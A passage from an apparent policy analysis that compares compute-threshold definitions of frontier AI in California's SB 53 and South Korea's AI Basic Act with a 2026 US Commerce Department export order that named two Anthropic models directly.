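The revenue test is also uncertain, because the $500 million that triggers the strictest duties includes the revenue of a developer's affiliates. The statute defines affiliates by control, and Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act* warns that they could include major investors. Suppose a technology company with $200 billion in revenue owns 30% of a laboratory that has $100 million in revenue and has trained a frontier model. If the investor's stake and contracts amount to control, the laboratory is a large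 developer and must write and follow a plan for catastrophic risk. Otherwise, it has only the basic duties.

Lawyers have long argued about what counts as control in company law, so they know how to approach the question. It matters particularly for AI because many laboratories depend on large technology companies for money and computing power. As a result, applying a definition that was meant to rest on two checkable numbers can depend on the wording of an investment agreement that few people have seen.

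California's Department of Technology has to deliver its first review of the definitions by January 1, 2027, four weeks after Kaplan disclosed that most of the 2026 Claude models fell below the threshold. ZwillGen notes that the review has to consider how the definitions fit with federal and international usage, which could complicate the choice of threshold. Keeping 10^26 would preserve agreement with New York and Illinois, which adopted California's figure. Lowering it to 10^25 would match the EU and cover more of the models that California's definition now excludes.

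According to ZwillGen, SB 53 acknowledges that smaller systems may pose risks and recommends that future safety laws not rely on computing power alone. The legislators evidently expected the threshold to become inaccurate, but only they can change it.

### South Korea's empty category

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. According to Jie's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (2026), the country was the first to impose safety requirements by law on "high-performance" AI, its term for something close to a frontier model. The act gives little detail about whom each duty applies to. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) explains that a presidential decree and ministry guidelines fill in much of the rest. The decree sets its compute threshold at 10^26 operations, the same as California's.

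When South Korea's law took effect, the government believed that no existing model met the test, according to a report reposted in Slashdot's *South Korea Launches Landmark Laws To Regulate AI*. This is surprising because outside estimates suggest that Grok 3 had crossed 10^26 operations eleven months earlier. The ministry may have been relying on other conditions in the rules, or it may not have accepted estimates that the developer had not confirmed. Someone who knew only the compute threshold could have reached a different conclusion from the regulator.

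No model met South Korea's definition in its first months, so that period provides almost no evidence of whether the definition is workable. If two officials each classify 100 models and both answer "no" every time, they agree on all 100, but the agreement expected by chance is also 100%. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is then zero divided by zero. The definition's workability will remain untested until a model comes close enough to meeting it that someone disputes the classification.

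Because no model meets the compute threshold, one criticism of the law is also weaker for now. ITIF's *Korea's Basic AI Act Risks Stalling the Engine It Seeks to Build* (2025) had called the threshold a blunt rule that would treat models as high-risk without targeting genuine harms. An unmet threshold can hardly hold back an industry, but it cannot protect anyone either. A Korean user of a dangerous model would have to rely on the act's separate rules on high-impact uses and generative AI. The government had also planned a grace period of at least a year, according to The Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives*, so an early dispute was never likely.

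### Two models, by name

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department restricted two models without using a general definition. It ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the company's newest models. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), the order cited "national security authorities", and the government did not publish it. Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models after U.S. government bars it* (2026) reported that Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers late that evening.

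Two weeks later the department let some "trusted" American organisations use Mythos 5 again (Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026)). On June 30 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence to export "the Mythos or Fable models" (quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026)).

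By naming the models, the department avoided the main weakness of a compute threshold. It didn't need a proxy for whatever worried it about these two models, so it could act whether or not their training had taken 10^26 operations, and nobody could escape the order by training more efficiently. The order also took effect within hours, whereas the department had needed a year to extend its chip controls to the chips that Nvidia redesigned. The order ended after 18 days, which limited the effect of any mistake.

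There was also no doubt about which models the department meant, although naming models still leaves borderline cases. It would be unclear whether the order covered a later version of Fable, or a smaller model trained on Fable's outputs and sold under another name, but the department could have clarified this in another letter.

The part of the order about people was harder to apply. American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so blocking users abroad would not have been enough. Anthropic probably had no quick way to tell which of its customers were American citizens, and Americans lost access along with everyone else. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises other developers to consider whether they need controls to check their users' nationality. The order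 described the technology as narrowly as possible, but it was over-inclusive in practice because of whom it covered.

The bigger problem was the lack of notice. A developer can read California's threshold before it commits money to a training run, and can plan for the duties or stay below the line. Anthropic had released both models before it learned that the restriction would apply to them, and its customers had no time to prepare. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). Companies therefore had no review process they could have watched for warning signs.

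Rival developers learned little from the episode that would help them predict the next order. They did not have the text of this one, and it was unclear why the department withdrew the restrictions, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). A company with a similar model could not tell whether the department had acted because of the model's abilities, a missing safeguard or something about Anthropic. It might delay a harmless release, or go ahead with one that officials would have stopped.

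Case-by-case decisions can be more transparent than this. Courts apply vague standards one dispute at a time, but they publish their reasons, so later parties can work out what a standard requires. When the European Commission designates a model below the AI Act's compute threshold, it has to apply criteria listed in the Act, so a developer can at least compare its model with them before release and prepare an argument. The Commerce Department could have published a similar list and kept most of its flexibility, without disclosing the details of any particular danger.
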